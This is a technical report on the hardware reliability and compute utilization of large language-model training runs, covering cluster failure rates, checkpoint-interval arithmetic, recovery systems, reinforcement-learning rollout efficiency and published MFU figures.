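The most widely cited failure rate comes from Meta's pretraining of Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one every 3.1 hours. That is one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours, so at this rate a single GPU would stop about once every six years.

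The table compares this rate with those of Meta's two research clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, and of a much smaller cluster that the infrastructure company Lablup describes in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). The last column shows the formula's result for each.

| Cluster | Chips | GPU-hours per failure | Time between failures with 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 50,700 | 3.1 hours |
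| RSC-1 | About 16,000 A100s | 29,500 | 1.8 hours |
| RSC-2 | About 8,000 A100s | 82,100 | 5.0 hours |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | 39,100 | 2.4 hours |

The rates differ by a factor of less than three, although the largest cluster has over 30 times as many chips as the smallest. Some of the difference comes from what each count includes. Meta's Llama 3 count includes software bugs, while its research-cluster count includes only failures Meta could trace to the cluster. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 480 GPUs, mentions hardware trouble almost every week. At Llama 3's rate, a cluster of that size would be interrupted every 4.4 days, or every five or six days counting only hardware faults.

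Kokolis and colleagues found that the rule matched their data for jobs on 32 to 4,096 GPUs. They use it to project a failure every 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes, at 131,072 GPUs. They also give 7.9 hours as the time between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs, but RSC-1's failure rate implies about 29 hours at that size and about seven hours at 4,096 GPUs.

Meta's GPUs were about as reliable as is typical, and the stops were frequent because the run used so many of them. GPUs and their memory caused 268 of Llama 3's 419 interruptions, or one per 79,000 GPU-hours. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 80,000 to 100,000 hours as the typical time between failures for a commodity GPU. At Llama 3's rate, a single GPU fails about once in nine years, so 16,384 of them together fail about five times a day.

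Failures aren't fully independent, however. RSC-1's failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per thousand server-days over the year, as driver bugs and bad network links came and went. A few servers also cause a disproportionate share of the problems. Meta found 24 "lemon" servers in RSC-1, about 1.2% of the cluster, that kept failing despite passing routine health checks. Finding and removing such servers cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for over half the times operators excluded a server from a job.

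### What happens during a stoppage

A stoppage has five parts, and the first two vary most. The durations below come from ByteDance and from Zhao, Wang and colleagues.

| Part | What happens | Typical duration with standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software notices that training has stopped | About a minute with a clear error message, ten minutes or more without |
| Replacement | Operators find the faulty machine and bring in another | 2–15 minutes to find it, sometimes hours |
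| Re-initialisation | The machines start their software and reconnect | Minutes, and about 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs in one case |
| Loading | The chips read the last checkpoint | Tens of seconds to minutes |
| Repeated work | The run redoes the steps since that checkpoint | Half the checkpoint interval on average |

ByteDance calls a failure explicit if an error message or log identifies the fault, and implicit otherwise. The most common implicit failure is a hang, in which the chips wait for a message that never arrives. Standard communication software waits ten minutes or more before it reports a timeout, because a shorter limit would stop runs in which one chip was only late. The chip that reports the timeout is often healthy and was waiting for the faulty one. ByteDance's engineers needed over an hour and a half to diagnose one hang by hand.

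A quick restart usually fails if the underlying fault is still there. Lablup's software retried failed jobs automatically, usually after about 11 minutes. It made 73 attempts across 12 sequences of retries, and only four of the sequences got training running again. Manual recovery had a lower success rate, 12.5%. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without them.

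### How often should a run save a checkpoint?

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work a run has to repeat after each failure. The Young-Daly formula, from papers published in 1974 and 2006, gives the interval between checkpoints that minimises the total time lost to saving and repeated work.

Let C be the time that training pauses for each checkpoint, T the interval between checkpoints and M the mean time between failures. The run pauses for C once in every interval T, so saving takes a share C ÷ T of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so it destroys T ÷ 2 of work on average. Failures happen once every M, so repeated work takes a share T ÷ 2M:

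share of time lost = C ÷ T + T ÷ 2M

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means that C ÷ T² equals 1 ÷ 2M. Solving for T gives the formula:

best interval = √(2 × C × M)

At this interval the two losses are equal, and together they come to √(2C ÷ M).

For Llama 3, M was about 11,100 seconds. If each checkpoint paused training for 30 seconds (an illustrative figure, not Meta's), the best interval between checkpoints would be √(2 × 30 × 11,100), or about 817 seconds (13.6 minutes). Each restart also takes some time R, which adds R ÷ M to the loss. The last column assumes R is five minutes.

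| Interval | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total | Total with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10.0% | 1.3% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 13.6 minutes | 3.7% | 3.7% | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| 30 minutes | 1.7% | 8.1% | 9.7% | 12.4% |
| 60 minutes | 0.8% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 19.7% |

Restart time doesn't change the best checkpoint interval, because each failure requires the same restart however recently the run saved. Doubling restart time from five to ten minutes would raise the minimum share of time lost from 10.0% to 12.7%. Moderate errors in the interval make little difference. Saving every 30 minutes, for example, loses only about two percentage points more than the optimum.

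The simple sum slightly overstates the loss because it treats the three parts as separate. Kokolis and colleagues derive a more exact expression, which for long jobs with little queueing is:

expected ETTR ≈ (1 − (R + T ÷ 2) ÷ M) ÷ (1 + C ÷ T)

With a 30-second checkpoint and a five-minute restart, this gives 90.3% for Llama 3's failure rate.

If GPUs failed as often as they did in Llama 3's training, a larger cluster of 131,072 GPUs would stop every 23 minutes. With the same checkpoint pause and restart time, the best checkpoint interval would shrink to just under five minutes, and the effective training time ratio (ETTR) would fall to roughly 60%. Cutting the pause to one second and the restart to 30 seconds would raise ETTR to about 94%. Developers of very large clusters therefore have more to gain from faster recovery than from adjusting the checkpoint interval.

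C includes only the time training is paused, which can be much shorter than the time needed to store the checkpoint. With asynchronous checkpointing, the chips copy their state to the host computer's memory and resume training while a background process writes the copy to storage. The background process can still slow training, because it competes with training for memory and network bandwidth.

### Llama 3 and Meta's other clusters

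Meta reports an effective training time above 90% for Llama 3 405B. Over 54 days, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions and 47 planned ones for maintenance and for changes to settings or data. Ten percent of that period is about 130 hours, so the run lost under 17 minutes per interruption on average, including time spent on checkpoints. Automatic systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

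| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of host computers | 32 | 8% |
| Other host components | 21 | 5% |
| Unexplained communication timeouts | 7 | 2% |

Meta's Llama 3 paper attributes 58.7% of unexpected interruptions to GPU problems, but its own counts give 64%. The difference comes from one line, which lists the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total instead of 35.3%. Later papers have introduced another error. Wan and colleagues, for example, cite Llama 3 as having a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that is the average for all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance and software bugs.

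Kokolis and colleagues studied 11 months of data from four million jobs on Meta's research clusters. On one cluster, RSC-1, hardware failures hit only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of GPU time, because large jobs are rare and more likely to be hit. Checkpoints preserved most of the work, so most of that time wasn't lost. For jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs that trained for at least two days, the effective training time ratio (ETTR) averaged about 0.9.

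That average is partly an estimate. Meta couldn't reliably track checkpoint and restart times across so many users, so the researchers assumed that each took five minutes and that every job saved at the Young-Daly interval. Users who saved once an hour out of habit may have done somewhat worse. The researchers estimate that RSC-1 would need either checkpoint pauses of about ten seconds or a failure rate more than six times lower to keep an ETTR of 0.9 on 12,000 GPUs.

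A failure can also make other jobs lose time, which a job-level ratio doesn't include. When a large, high-priority job restarts, it may push smaller jobs off their machines. One 1,024-GPU job on RSC-1 failed and restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times. Such interruptions accounted for 16% of the productive time RSC-1 lost to hardware failures.

According to PyTorch's post, effective training time across Meta's whole fleet also passed 90% by the end of 2025 for offline training (as opposed to continuous updating of models in use). This is an average over many jobs, and the post notes that overheads can be substantial on some of the largest runs, so it is weak evidence about the goodput of any one large language model.

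### ByteDance's 97%

ByteDance built ByteRobust to detect faults and restart training automatically. Wan and colleagues report an effective training time ratio (ETTR) of up to 97% for a three-month run that trained a dense model with over 70 billion parameters on 9,600 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. Later in the run, the cumulative ratio fell slightly when engineers introduced new code for long texts and hardware problems became more frequent.

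ByteRobust resolved 175 incidents in this run, of which 20 were deliberate restarts to change code or data. If the 97% held for all three months, the run lost about 65 hours, or 22 minutes per incident. A second run on the same cluster trained a mixture-of-experts model with over 200 billion parameters. It had 125 incidents in one month, and its ETTR was lower. ByteDance attributes the difference to the amount of custom code such models need, which leads to more rollbacks and restarts.

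Over three months, ByteRobust identified 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones across 778,135 training jobs on ByteDance's whole platform. Most of those jobs must have been small, so the totals can't be used to estimate how often a large run fails.

The platform's incident records also list 9,582 manual restarts, about 17% of all incidents. ETTR counts each one as a loss, but many of them made training faster. Engineers started both large runs with fairly basic software and improved it during training. MFU eventually reached 1.25 times its initial value in the dense run and 1.58 times in the mixture-of-experts run. A speedup of that size saves far more time than the few minutes a restart takes, so the run with the highest goodput won't necessarily finish first.

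### Slow chips and silent errors

Some faults slow a run without stopping it. Slow machines like those ByteDance found while developing MegaScale lower a run's MFU but leave its goodput unchanged. An estimate that combines goodput with an MFU measured when all machines were running at normal speed will therefore be too high.

*From Detection to Recovery* summarises two studies of production clusters. In one, slow components affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed their completion by about 35% on average. In the other, slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours. The second study attributed the slowdowns mostly to uneven workloads and pauses in the software, so replacing hardware would recover only part of this loss.

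Heat can slow an entire cluster. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs lowered their clock speeds in the midday heat. Tools for finding faults can also slow training. ByteDance traced one drop in MFU to a diagnostic tool that had removed a setting that locked the GPUs' clock speed.

Silent data corruption is a wrong calculation that produces no error message. Because the chips combine their gradients at every step, one wrong result can enter every copy of the model. Sometimes the loss visibly jumps or becomes NaN (not a number). A small mistake may pass unnoticed while MFU and goodput both look normal.

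Such errors are rare on any one chip but occur regularly in large runs. Google expected one to affect Gemini 1.0's training every week or two, and Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to them, an average of one every nine days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that the heavy load of training can expose defects that the manufacturer's tests missed.

For Gemini 2.5, Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the chips' intermediate values. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those involved real hardware corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700, counting only corrupted steps that looked suspicious. The repeats took very little time compared with the older procedure, in which engineers could spend many hours searching for the faulty machine and then had to redo every step it might have spoiled.

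ByteDance found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults. As a last resort, its ByteRobust system replays a smaller version of the training job on separate groups of machines. With 24 machines, it first forms six groups of four and notes which group gives a wrong result. It then regroups the machines so that no two from the same original group are together, and tests again. The faulty machine is the only one that was in both groups with wrong results. This method assumes that the fault reappears during the replay and that only one machine has it. In 19 large jobs, ByteDance needed the replay for 1.23% of failures.

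In ByteDance's two large runs, incidents in which a value became NaN ("not a number") took an average of 71 minutes to resolve, compared with about a minute and a half for ordinary GPU software errors.

### How developers shorten recovery

Most improvements keep a recent copy of the training state close to the chips. For Gemini 1.0, Google kept redundant copies in the memory of other machines, so after a failure the chips could recover from an intact copy instead of reading a checkpoint from storage. Google credits this with raising the goodput of its largest job from 85% to 97%. Google compared production jobs rather than running a controlled test, so other improvements may have contributed.

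ByteRobust also stores checkpoint copies on other machines, sending them when the network would otherwise be idle. In a benchmark on 16,384 NVIDIA L20 GPUs, it saved a checkpoint at every step while lowering MFU by less than 1%. Each save paused training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for the standard Megatron-LM method. Saving at every step should limit the work lost in a failure to at most a few steps, as long as a usable copy survives.

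Spare machines shorten the replacement stage. ByteRobust installs their software and checks their health in advance. It keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, assuming that machines fail independently, which means four spares for 1,024 machines. If a hang seems to come from one group of eight machines, ByteRobust replaces all eight, even though usually only one or two are faulty, because finding the faulty ones would keep thousands of GPUs waiting.

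Goodput doesn't account for servers held idle as spares. The LLM360 K2 run kept four servers in reserve for 60 in use, about 6% of the total, while ByteDance kept four in 1,024, or 0.4%. A large pool needs proportionally fewer spares because several machines rarely fail at once.

FFTrainer shortens several stages of recovery at once. At every step, it sends a neighbouring machine only the parts of the training state that no other chip holds, which reduces the checkpoint to a tenth of its size or less. Replacement machines also load the model while they reconnect to the network. In tests on 128 GPUs, recovery time fell from about 1,000 seconds to 29. If recovery times were the same on 16,384 GPUs, the share of time lost at Llama 3's failure rate would fall from 9% to 0.3%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because reconnecting takes longer on larger clusters.

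Another approach is to keep training without the failed chips. Gemini 2.5 trained on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in different data centres, and hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour. After each failure, the system dropped the affected block of chips and continued at about 97% of full speed until the block was repaired. Dropping a block took tens of seconds, while waiting for replacements would have taken ten minutes or more. At three interruptions an hour, ten-minute waits would have taken up half the run. The run spent about 3.3% of its time on dropping and restoring blocks, and a similar share on rare cases where the method failed.

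*Decoupled DiLoCo* divides the chips among several learners that train largely independently, so a failure in one doesn't stop the rest. In its simulations, a system with eight learners has about the same goodput as a single learner with an eighth as many chips.

Many failures leave the hardware usable. For instance, a memory error may crash the training program while the GPU can continue. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a system for these cases. A separate process on the same machine holds the model's state, so it survives the crash, and a second copy of the training program is ready to take over. The run loses almost no completed work and doesn't have to load a checkpoint.

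In tests on 6 and 72 A100s, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best alternatives and raised the share of productive time by up to 13.7 percentage points. The gain in productive time was this large because the researchers triggered a failure every ten minutes, about 19 times as often as Llama 3's cluster stopped. Without Leto, one recovery on 64 GPUs took 88 seconds, including 53 seconds of repeated work, even with checkpoints in memory and spare machines ready. At Llama 3's rate, 88-second recoveries would take up only 0.8% of the time, so Leto could save less than one percentage point. With a failure every 14 minutes, as Kokolis and colleagues project for 131,072 GPUs, the same recoveries would take up 10.6%.

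Leto's benefit also depends on how many failures leave the hardware usable, because it falls back on ordinary checkpoints for the rest. Restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in the 19 large jobs at ByteDance. Kim and colleagues cite a study of a 256-GPU cluster in which the share was 73%.

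## How does reinforcement learning change utilization?

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it generated, and most of the chips spend their time generating that text. Generation needs far less arithmetic per byte of memory traffic than pretraining, so the whole cluster runs at a much smaller share of its peak. In one test on 128 H800s, the published speed implies a utilization of about 5%, even after the developers had doubled it. MFU figures for reinforcement learning are often much higher because they cover only the training chips.

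### What the generating chips do

In each step, the model attempts a set of tasks, such as solving maths problems or fixing software bugs, usually several times each. Each attempt, called a rollout, can be a single answer or a long series of actions, such as running code and reading the output. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and the training chips adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

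In pretraining, the whole text exists in advance, so a chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters from memory. In a rollout, each token depends on the previous ones, so the model generates one token at a time and the chip has to read the parameters again for each one. Memory bandwidth therefore limits a B300 generating a single rollout to about 0.3% of its BF16 peak.

Generating many rollouts at once raises the limit on utilization, because the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them. With 64 rollouts, the limit is about 20%. But each rollout needs its own stored attention data, called the KV cache, which grows with the text. The caches take up memory, which limits the number of rollouts, and the chip must also read them for each token. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes memory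 bandwidth as the main constraint on generation and arithmetic speed as the main requirement for training.

Rollouts also differ greatly in length. *RollPacker* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 H800s, and generation took about 70% of each step. Activity in the chips' processing blocks peaked near 80%, then fell to zero on chips that had finished their answers and were waiting for others to finish the longest ones. Even the 80% peak overstates how much arithmetic the chips were doing, because a block can count as active while it waits for data.

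Adding chips does little to shorten a long rollout, because its tokens must be generated one after another. During reinforcement learning for Reflection AI's Beam, the median rollout took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took more than an hour. If a step needed 256 such rollouts and their lengths were independent, more than 99% of steps would include at least one that took more than an hour.

Tool calls add further delays. A rollout produces no tokens while a program runs or a judge model scores an answer. The chip can work on other rollouts meanwhile, but it has to keep the paused rollout's cache or recompute it later.

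After each update, the generating chips also need the new parameters. A BF16 copy of Beam is about 1,000 GB. Reflection AI sent it from the training chips' memory without saving it to storage first, and the generating chips paused to check it.

Faster training chips alone therefore have a limited effect. *miniTE* (2026), a system from InfiX.ai and NVIDIA, made training updates on eight B300s 1.39 times as fast as in BF16 by doing part of the arithmetic in FP4. That test used fixed text, but in full reinforcement learning, converting and synchronizing the parameters was a bottleneck. Even without that delay, if generation takes 70% of a step and training the rest, a 1.39-fold speedup in training shortens the step by only about 8%.

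### Synchronous and asynchronous designs

A synchronous system works in strict order:

1. The generating chips load the newest parameters and generate every rollout in the batch.
2. Programs or judge models score the rollouts.
3. The training chips calculate the gradients and update the parameters.
4. The generating chips receive the new parameters and start the next batch.

If generation and training use separate chips and take equally long, each group of chips is idle half the time. Running both stages on the same chips avoids this, but the chips still wait for the longest rollouts.

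Asynchronous systems overlap the stages, and they differ in how they handle unfinished rollouts when new parameters arrive:

- **One step behind:** The generating chips work on the next batch while the training chips process the last one. This hides the training time, but each batch still waits for its slowest rollout.
- **Updates during rollouts:** The generating chips switch to the new parameters partway through a rollout and carry on. One rollout can then contain tokens from several versions of the model, and the chips may have to recompute its KV cache after each switch.
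- **Several versions at once:** Some chips keep the old parameters until their rollouts finish, while others start new rollouts with the latest version. Hu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan built such a system, DORA.

Asynchronous systems can run generation and training on the same chips. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system in which the two stages take turns. When enough rollouts have finished, training interrupts those still in progress.

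Three papers from 2026 measured the gains from such designs using Alibaba's Qwen models: *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues), *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues) and *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues).

| Source | Model and chips | Measure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Qwen-3.8-27B, 8 B200s | MFU of the training chips | 24.0% (synchronous) | 45.4% (one step behind) |
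| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, 128 H800s | Tokens trained per second | 16,100 (synchronous) | 34,135 (several versions) |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 32 H800s | Idle time of the training chips | 55.8% (asynchronous) | 15.5% (ReFlow) |

In the synchronous B200 test, four of the eight GPUs generated rollouts and the other four trained. Generating and scoring the rollouts took 650 seconds per step and training took 646, so the training GPUs were idle for about half of each step. Overlapping the stages nearly doubled their MFU without speeding up the training computation itself. Kang and colleagues count only the training GPUs and their FLOP, so their 45.4% MFU would be 22.7% if the same FLOP were spread over all eight GPUs.

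For DORA, the same kind of calculation gives much lower numbers. At six FLOP per parameter per token, 34,135 tokens per second works out to 5.2% of the BF16 peak of all 128 GPUs, compared with 2.4% for the synchronous baseline. Including the FLOP for generation raises these figures to 6.9% and 3.3%. Attention, which the calculation leaves out, would raise them further for long answers. The gains can be larger when rollouts vary more. With a mixture-of-experts model of about 500 billion parameters on 4,096 accelerators, Hu and colleagues made generation 3.6 times as fast for mathematics and up to 6.2 times as fast for agentic tasks.

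Training chips can still be idle much of the time in an asynchronous design. In the baseline that Tian and colleagues used, they were idle for more than half of each step because generation was too slow, while the generating chips were idle for only 3.5%. ReFlow moves chips between the two roles and trains on some recent rollouts a second time. It processed up to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as existing systems, but this count includes the reused tokens, which probably teach the model less than new ones. The better evidence for ReFlow is that the 8-billion-parameter model reached similar training scores in considerably less time.

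### The price of older rollouts

When an asynchronous system trains on a rollout, the model has usually changed since generating it, a lag called staleness. To compensate, the software weights each token by how likely the current model is to produce it compared with the older version, and limits how far the weight can move. The correction is imperfect, and a large lag can slow learning or make it unstable.

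The effect of staleness varies between experiments. Hu and colleagues found that training progressed somewhat more slowly per step with up to three versions in use than with one, although both stayed close to the synchronous baseline. In *RLAX* (2025), which describes a system for TPUs, doubling the permitted lag cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds. Doubling the lag didn't slow learning per step in the main experiments, but high staleness did in a smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter model.

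Kang and colleagues found that after 128 GPU-hours of training each, models trained on fresh rollouts scored 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points higher on software and terminal tasks than models trained on rollouts from one step earlier. The fresh rollouts came from ThunderSync, a design that calculates each rollout's gradient as soon as its score arrives but updates the parameters only when the batch is complete. Each gradient's weight depends on the scores of the other attempts at the same task, so ThunderSync applies the weights at the end.

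ThunderSync's training chips reached an MFU of 45.9%, almost the same as the 45.4% reached by the system running one step behind. MFU therefore doesn't measure the harm from staleness. ThunderSync still has to wait for the longest rollout before each update, and the tests used only eight GPUs, so it may help less in a run where some rollouts take hours.

### Beam's four weeks of reinforcement learning

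Reflection AI used about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks to train Beam on agentic tasks. At its largest, the system had 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generating rollouts. The ratio of generating to training GPUs varied between 3.9 and 5.4. If all these chips ran throughout, the phase took about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as Beam's pretraining. The post-training campaign produced over 100 million rollouts, including those from preparatory tests and a later phase that merged two specialised models. Twelve production jobs produced more than 80 million of them.

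The system was fully asynchronous. In about one in five training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours, so a synchronous design would have left thousands of chips waiting. The generating chips loaded new parameters during rollouts. By the time the training chips used a token, the model was on average five versions ahead of the one that had generated it. The largest source of this lag was uneven progress among attempts at the same task.

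Reflection AI had to keep adjusting the number of simultaneous rollouts, because running too few left the training chips short of data and running too many made the data older. Beyond a certain point, adding more only made each rollout slower.

The generating chips also processed a lot of input. In a long task, the model receives the growing conversation again at every turn, and after an update the chips recompute the earlier text with the new parameters. The cache supplied over 94% of the input, but the remaining input tokens still outnumbered the generated ones for much of the run. During those periods, counting only generated tokens would leave out more than half of the tokens these chips processed.

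Failures were less disruptive in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Reflection AI recorded 99 failures, but only about 16% involved the training side and required restarting the whole job. When a chip generating rollouts failed, the system could repair the affected part and retry the lost rollouts while training continued.

Reflection AI gives no MFU for this phase, but a rough calculation suggests that overall utilization was low. Over four weeks, 10,496 GPUs with a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s could perform 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If there were 100 million rollouts averaging 50,000 generated tokens, generating and training on all of them would take 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.6% of that capacity. The average length is a guess, and the calculation omits attention and input tokens, so the true share could be several times higher. Assuming 40% utilization, which is plausible for a good pretraining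 run, would instead give 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Which FLOP count as training?

Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes the usual 6. Researchers combine these in different ways:

| Source | FLOP per parameter | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| *Planner-R1* | 6 per trained token | Parameter updates only |
| *SFT-then-RL* | 8 per token | Generation and training |
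| *Understanding Reasoning* | 10 per token | Generation, training and a pass through a reference model |
| *Reuse your FLOPs* | 2 per generated token and 6 per trained token | Generation and training, counted separately |

*Planner-R1* (2025) leaves out the FLOP used for generation because its training software doesn't report them. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes them. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a second model, the reference model, also processes every rollout; without it, the count falls to 8. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also counts the FLOP used for rollouts that the researchers generate in advance and reject.

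Counting generation and training separately matters because developers discard many rollouts. Some finish too late, and others belong to a group in which every attempt received the same score, which gives the model nothing to learn from under the usual method.

Suppose a model with 20 billion active parameters generates a million rollouts of 20,000 tokens each. Generation takes 2 × (20 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^9) = 8 × 10^20 FLOP, however many rollouts the developer keeps:

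| Share of rollouts used for training | Training FLOP only | Training and generation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 × 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.0 × 10^21 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 2.4 × 10^20 | 1.04 × 10^21 | 4.3 |

The narrower count measures the work that directly changed the parameters, while the wider count includes generation and is closer to the total work the chips did. Any legal threshold has to specify which count applies, as the European Commission's guidelines do for the EU threshold. The utilization figure has to use the same count, because multiplying chip capacity by a utilization figure that includes generation gives a compute total that also includes generation.

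The gap can be even larger in practice. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks. The generation stage processed 2.49 billion tokens, but the model trained on only 108 million. Training took 5.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and adding generation brought the total to 4.6 × 10^19, almost nine times as much. Discarded rollouts explain only part of this gap, because at least 40% of the groups remained in each batch. The generation count also includes text the model read, and it probably includes the same conversation again at every turn. If the software cached earlier turns, the chips did less arithmetic than the larger total indicates.

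## What have developers reported, and why do their figures differ?

Nearly all the utilization figures that developers publish are for pretraining, and recent ones range from 18% to 56% of the BF16 peak. Some of that spread is real, since chips of the same type can differ two- or threefold in useful arithmetic per second. The rest arises because developers count operations differently, use different peaks, and average over different periods. The published figures are also a skewed sample. The lowest figure for a leading developer, 11% at xAI, became public only because journalists learned of an internal memo.

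### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports a pretraining speed of 390 TFLOP/s per GPU, using FP8 on 32,000 GPUs. It doesn't specify the chip, how FLOPs were counted, or the MFU. If the GPUs were H100s, like those that trained Llama 3, the speed was 39% of the BF16 peak or 20% of the FP8 peak.

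Llama 3 405B ran at 400 TFLOP/s per GPU in BF16 and Behemoth at 390 in FP8, so Meta's move to FP8 didn't raise the speed per GPU. FP8 may only have offset the slowdown from an MoE model and a cluster twice as large. Meta's training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth processed 30 trillion, the 6ND rule gives 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 32,000 GPUs 48 days at 390 TFLOP/s each, without interruptions.

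Huawei reached 30.0% MFU on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025) gives a figure of up to 47% for Baidu. Baidu's model card, *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B-PT*, lists FP8 among the training techniques, but the 47% is probably a share of the BF16 peak. On an H100-class chip, 47% of the FP8 peak would be 930 TFLOP/s, two and a half times what NVIDIA achieved with FP8 in its DeepSeek-V3 benchmark on H100s. 47% of the BF16 peak would be 465 TFLOP/s, which is more plausible.

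Several smaller projects have also published figures. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports roughly 41% for a dense 32-billion-parameter model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data as a safeguard, reports 56% on H100s. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median MFU of about 20% for continued training of small Qwen models on Turkish legal text. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a "sustained peak" of about 31% for an MoE model trained on older A100s.

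The table combines these with results from earlier sections. An asterisk marks anything calculated or inferred rather than reported. The calculations use BF16 peaks of 312 TFLOP/s for the A100, 989 for the H100 and H800, and 2,500 for the B300 and GB300. The calculation for Beam instead uses Reflection AI's figure of 2,250. The rows from 2022 to 2024 are included for historical comparison.

| Run | Date | Type | Chips | Format | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | What the figure covers |
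|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 (history) | Dense | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 127* | 46.2% | Observed training speed |
| MegaScale, 175B model | 2024 (history) | Dense | 12,288 Ampere GPUs | 16-bit* | 172* | 55.2% | Scaling test |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 (history) | Dense | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 400 | 41% | Running time only |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 (history) | MoE | 2,048 H800 | FP8 and higher | 385 | 38.9% | Measured training speed |
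| Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta | April 2025 | MoE | 32,000 GPUs | FP8 | 390 | 39%* if H100 | Unspecified |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | May 2025 | MoE | About 6,000 Ascend | – | – | 30.0% | – |
| ERNIE 4.5, from TechNode | July 2025 | MoE | – | FP8 and higher | – | Up to 47% | Best value |
| *Deep Ignorance* | August 2025 | Dense | 128 H100 | BF16 | 558 | 56% | Average of all runs |
| *Olmo 3*, 32B model | December 2025 | Dense | H100-class* | BF16 | 405* | 41% | Typical training speed |
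| *Mecellem Models*, 1.7B model | January 2026 | Dense | Up to 400 H100 | BF16 | 201–205* | 20.3–20.7% | Medians without checkpoints and validation |
| *EngGPT2* | March 2026 | MoE | A100 | 16-bit* | 97* | About 31% | "Sustained peak" |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, NVIDIA | March 2026 | MoE | 256 GB300 | FP8 | 1,233 | 49%* | Short test with even routing |
| 1.2-trillion-parameter model, Tao and colleagues | October 2026 | MoE | 512 B300 | FP8 | 858 | 34%* | One measured configuration |
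| Beam, Reflection AI | November 2026 | MoE | 6,144 GB300 | Mostly BF16 | 405* | 18% | All executed steps |

### Differences in counting

Four of the MoE runs in the table have a published speed in FP8. Their speeds are 34–49% of the BF16 peak, similar to the results for large dense models, but only 17–25% of the FP8 peak. Both columns of percentages are correct, but a reader who mixes them could conclude either that MoE models run as efficiently as dense ones or that they run half as efficiently.

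The treatment of attention can change which of two runs appears more efficient. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU and the 32-billion-parameter version at 1,960. The published MFUs are 43% and 41%, so the smaller model seems slightly more efficient. But at six FLOP per parameter per token, which leaves out attention, each GPU performed 323 TFLOP/s for the smaller model and 376 TFLOP/s, or 16% more, for the larger one.

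Attention probably explains the reversal, since it makes up a bigger share of the smaller model's work on the same 8,192-token texts. If 376 TFLOP/s plus some attention compute is 41% of the chip's peak, that peak must be at least 917 TFLOP/s, which fits an H100.

Reported utilization depends on whether the developer counts recomputation. Tao and colleagues report 858 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic per chip for a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on Ai2's newer MoE system. The run recomputes every layer to save memory. Repeating the forward pass adds about a third to the FLOP, so each chip executed roughly 1,140 TFLOP/s. Counting the repeated work, as hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) does, raises the run's utilization from 34% to 46% of the BF16 peak.

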